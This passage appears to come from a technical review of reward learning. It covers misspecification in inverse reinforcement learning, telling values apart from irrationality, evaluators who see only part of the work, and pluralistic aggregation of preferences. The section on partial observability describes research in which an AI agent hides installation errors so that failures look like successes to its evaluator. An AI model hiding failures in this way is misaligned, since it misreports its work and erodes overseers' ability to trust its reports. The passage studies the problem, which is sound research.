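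The encouraging result requires the log-likelihood to curve downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the real person's choices and the model's. In simulated grids and a moon-landing game, the reward error grew smoothly as people became more short-sighted or misjudged the physics more. The researchers also trained an imitator on landings by ten real people and used it as the true human. As they moved the assumed model towards the imitator, the reward error fell. But the system in these experiments had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

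*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows far more reward functions and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. The discount factor sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If the system has this factor even slightly wrong, it can learn a reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

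Suppose the system assumes the person's discount factor is 0.98, and a reward function gives a bonus of 980 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. The two terms cancel, because 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. This function therefore predicts the same behaviour as one without them, and the system may learn either. If the person's real discount factor is 0.99, the sum is 980 − 990 = −10, so each visit is a loss of 10. Making both terms a thousand times larger increases the loss to 10,000, but the sum the system calculates is still 0.

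The same thing happens when the model of what actions lead to is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that people seem to discount hyperbolically, which no constant discount factor can capture.

These papers disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best, which rules out the room example, where many rewards fit equally well. The danger comes from a small error combined with a large set of equivalent rewards. A developer can reduce it by limiting the size of rewards or the number of features, at the risk of excluding the true reward. The pessimistic theorem also shows only that the system could learn a bad reward, not that it usually would.

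### Values or irrationality?

Better observation of people should in principle correct many of these errors. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone could never separate what people value from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. We see only the behaviour, and any reward function can be paired with a planner that would produce it. Three such pairs fit the behaviour of the assistant's user.

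| Reward | Planner | Chance of picking brief |
|---|---|---|
| Brief is better by 0.85 | Usually picks the better answer (β = 1) | 0.7 |
| Thorough is better by 0.85 | Usually picks the worse answer (β = −1) | 0.7 |
| No preference | Picks brief 70% of the time out of habit | 0.7 |

All three have the same likelihood, and no further question is guaranteed to separate them. A medical question would distinguish the 0.7 hypothesis from its twin, but for each reward we can find a planner that also predicts the user's medical choices.

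Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that produces the behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some useless pairs are about as simple as this limit allows, because a few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into one. One such pair has no values and a planner that outputs the behaviour whatever the reward. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and has a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

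A sensible pair of planner and reward has to contain more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a realistic planner would need to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. The claim that sensible pairs are more complex is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes that complexity is measured in a reasonable programming language. But reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes almost no code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

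In a best-fit system, the designer has therefore already chosen between the explanations by assuming a planner. A keep-all system that allowed every planner would keep every reward function, so its bounds would never move, as with belief inertia. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy, some reward gives a regret of at least half the largest possible. On an everyday question where either answer might be better by 2.2, tossing a coin guarantees a regret of at most 1.1, and no policy guarantees less. A likelihood cut-off doesn't help, because all the pairs that fit perfectly have a γ of 1. A Bayesian system needs a prior that favours sensible pairs, and a preference for simplicity doesn't provide one. Asking the user also fails without further assumptions, because someone who usually picks the worse answer might also ask for it.

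Inferring values requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one about values or rationality that can't be learned from observation. This assumption can be fairly weak. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that if people try every action sometimes and take the best ones most often, inference with the standard noisy model still identifies the best actions, even if the exact probabilities follow another formula. The assistant would only need to assume that, more than half the time, users pick the answer they value more. This rules out the second and third rows of the table. The assumption seems safe for recipes, but less so for someone who opens a news feed every evening and regrets it. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and covers only the environment where the system observed the person.

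### Evaluators who see only part of the work

People who choose sensibly can also mislead a system if they didn't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while an evaluator reads its log. The agent can hide error messages, so a failed installation may leave the same clean log as a successful one.

In a simplified version, suppose a success is worth 2, an openly reported failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. The evaluator thinks a clean log means success with probability 0.8, so a clean log has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2, which is 2.2 more than a reported failure. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the evaluator therefore prefers the clean log 90% of the time, even when it hides a failure.

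A system that assumes the evaluator saw everything would expect a hidden failure to beat a reported one only 27% of the time under the true rewards. If the hidden failure wins nine comparisons out of ten, the true rewards have a γ of about 0.00014. Cut-offs of 1/8 and 1/32 both exclude them, and more feedback of this kind lowers their γ further.

Lang and colleagues prove that, with deterministic observations, an agent whose policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't the best does at least one of two things. It makes the evaluator overrate it more than they would overrate the best policy, or it sacrifices real value to stop the evaluator underrating it. An agent does the second if it fills the log with detail the user would rather not read, to prove that it did the work.

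If the system models the evaluator's beliefs correctly, the true rewards fit the feedback again, but so do others. Any values with 0.8 × success + 0.2 × hidden failure = 1.2 predict the same choices. For example, a success could be worth 1 and a hidden failure 2, and an agent with those values would prefer a hidden failure to a success. In general, the feedback can't rule out any change to the rewards that leaves the evaluator's expected value for every observation the same. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity.

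Keeping every hypothesis that fits the feedback can help here. If rewards have to lie between −3 and 3, a success is worth at least 0.75 under all of these hypotheses, while a hidden failure might be worth −3. A system that plans for the worst case would therefore avoid hiding errors. Without limits on the rewards, the set of hypotheses would be uninformative.

The researchers tested four small cases with simulated evaluators and unlimited data. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with the correct model of the evaluator found it in three cases. It failed in the fourth because of the remaining ambiguity. One of the three successes also had some ambiguity, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, which agrees with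 Hong and colleagues' encouraging result. To reduce the ambiguity, developers could pay evaluators to inspect some runs in full.

### One uncertain person or many who differ

So far we have assumed one true reward. Now suppose the assistant collects ten choices from each of 100 users. Seventy-five of them pick the brief answer 90% of the time, and 25 pick it 10% of the time. Together they choose "brief" about 700 times out of 1,000, as 100 copies of the original user would.

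The 0.7 hypothesis fits the pooled data best, although it is true of no user. The 0.9 hypothesis, which is true of three quarters of the users, has a γ of about 10⁻⁶⁷, and the 0.1 hypothesis, which is true of the rest, has a γ of about 10⁻⁴⁴⁸. Any usual cut-off would exclude both. A typical user who wants thorough answers picks "brief" one time in ten, so the 0.1 hypothesis would fit that user best if the assistant scored each user's choices separately.

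This requires knowing who made each choice and having enough choices from each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each identified labeller their own blend of a few shared reward functions, so that other people's data can help when a labeller has provided little. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) found that matching models to individual labellers worked well when each supplied plenty of labels, but drawing from the pooled labels worked better when each supplied few.

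Pairwise comparisons can't reveal the mix of preferences in a population if the data doesn't show who made each comparison. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying such hidden groups requires rankings of at least three answers.

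A single reward function also can't represent some majority preferences. If three people rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites earlier work which found that such cycles become almost certain as the number of labellers grows. It also cites a finding that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank.

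Voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one labeller can ruin the result of a pessimistic pooled method by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. It also proves that any method that never rewards misreporting achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labellers. Taking the median of the labellers' estimated rewards reduces the incentive to lie, but the paper's guarantee for this approach needs further assumptions about the available policies and the data.

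### Pairwise calibrated rewards

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose learning a weighted set of reward functions that reproduces the disagreement. For each pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher should equal the share of people who prefer it. A set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between that weight and that share averages at most ε across pairs. Three equally weighted functions, one for each person, match the cycle above exactly.

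Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single question with known vote shares, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. If we draw k people at random and use their reward functions, the expected squared gap between the sample's share and the true share p is p(1 − p)/k for each pair, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw must do as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for ε = 0.01.

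The researchers also prove that removing extreme functions reduces calibration only slightly if the set is already very well calibrated. With ε = 0.01 and a rule strict enough to limit the removed weight to 10%, a function would have to disagree with people more than 120% of the time to count as extreme, which is impossible, so the rule would remove nothing. Looser rules could remove functions that represent real minorities. If our two groups of users disagreed about everything, a function for the smaller group would contradict a random person about three times as often as one for the larger group.

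In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the vote shares, then train each new one on the remaining error and readjust the weights. They tested this on four datasets with an 8-billion-parameter language model. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than any single reward function can achieve, and adding more than about six helped little. However, the comparison counts a single function as one vote for the answer it scores higher, so on a 70–30 split its error is at least 0.3², or 0.09. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict that split exactly with a reward difference of 0.85. But an AI that used this model to pick the higher-scoring answer would always pick the brief one, even though 30% of the votes went to the other.

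Matching the votes is a different goal from covering one true reward. When the assistant is unsure about a single user, the weights on its hypotheses express doubt, and more data should concentrate them on the truth. If the weights instead represent a population split 75% to 25%, they should settle at those proportions. A set of reward functions that matches the votes perfectly may also not contain anyone's real reward. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Two equally weighted functions that rank the answers B, A, C and C, A, B would match the population's votes on every pair, but nobody in it holds either function's ranking.

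The method also treats every slip as a difference in values. If 100 identical users all preferred brief answers but each picked "brief" only 70% of the time, a calibrated set would give 30% of its weight to functions that favour thorough answers. Asking the same people the same questions again would help distinguish slips from differences in values, because slips vary between occasions much more than lasting preferences do.

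An AI can use a calibrated set of reward functions by showing several answers, letting the user choose a function, or picking a function at random in proportion to its weight. For the 75 users who prefer brief answers and the 25 who prefer thorough ones, random picking would give people their preferred style 62.5% of the time. Always answering briefly would raise that to 75%, but the 25 would never get the thorough answers they prefer. If each user could state a preference, nearly all of them would get the style they want.
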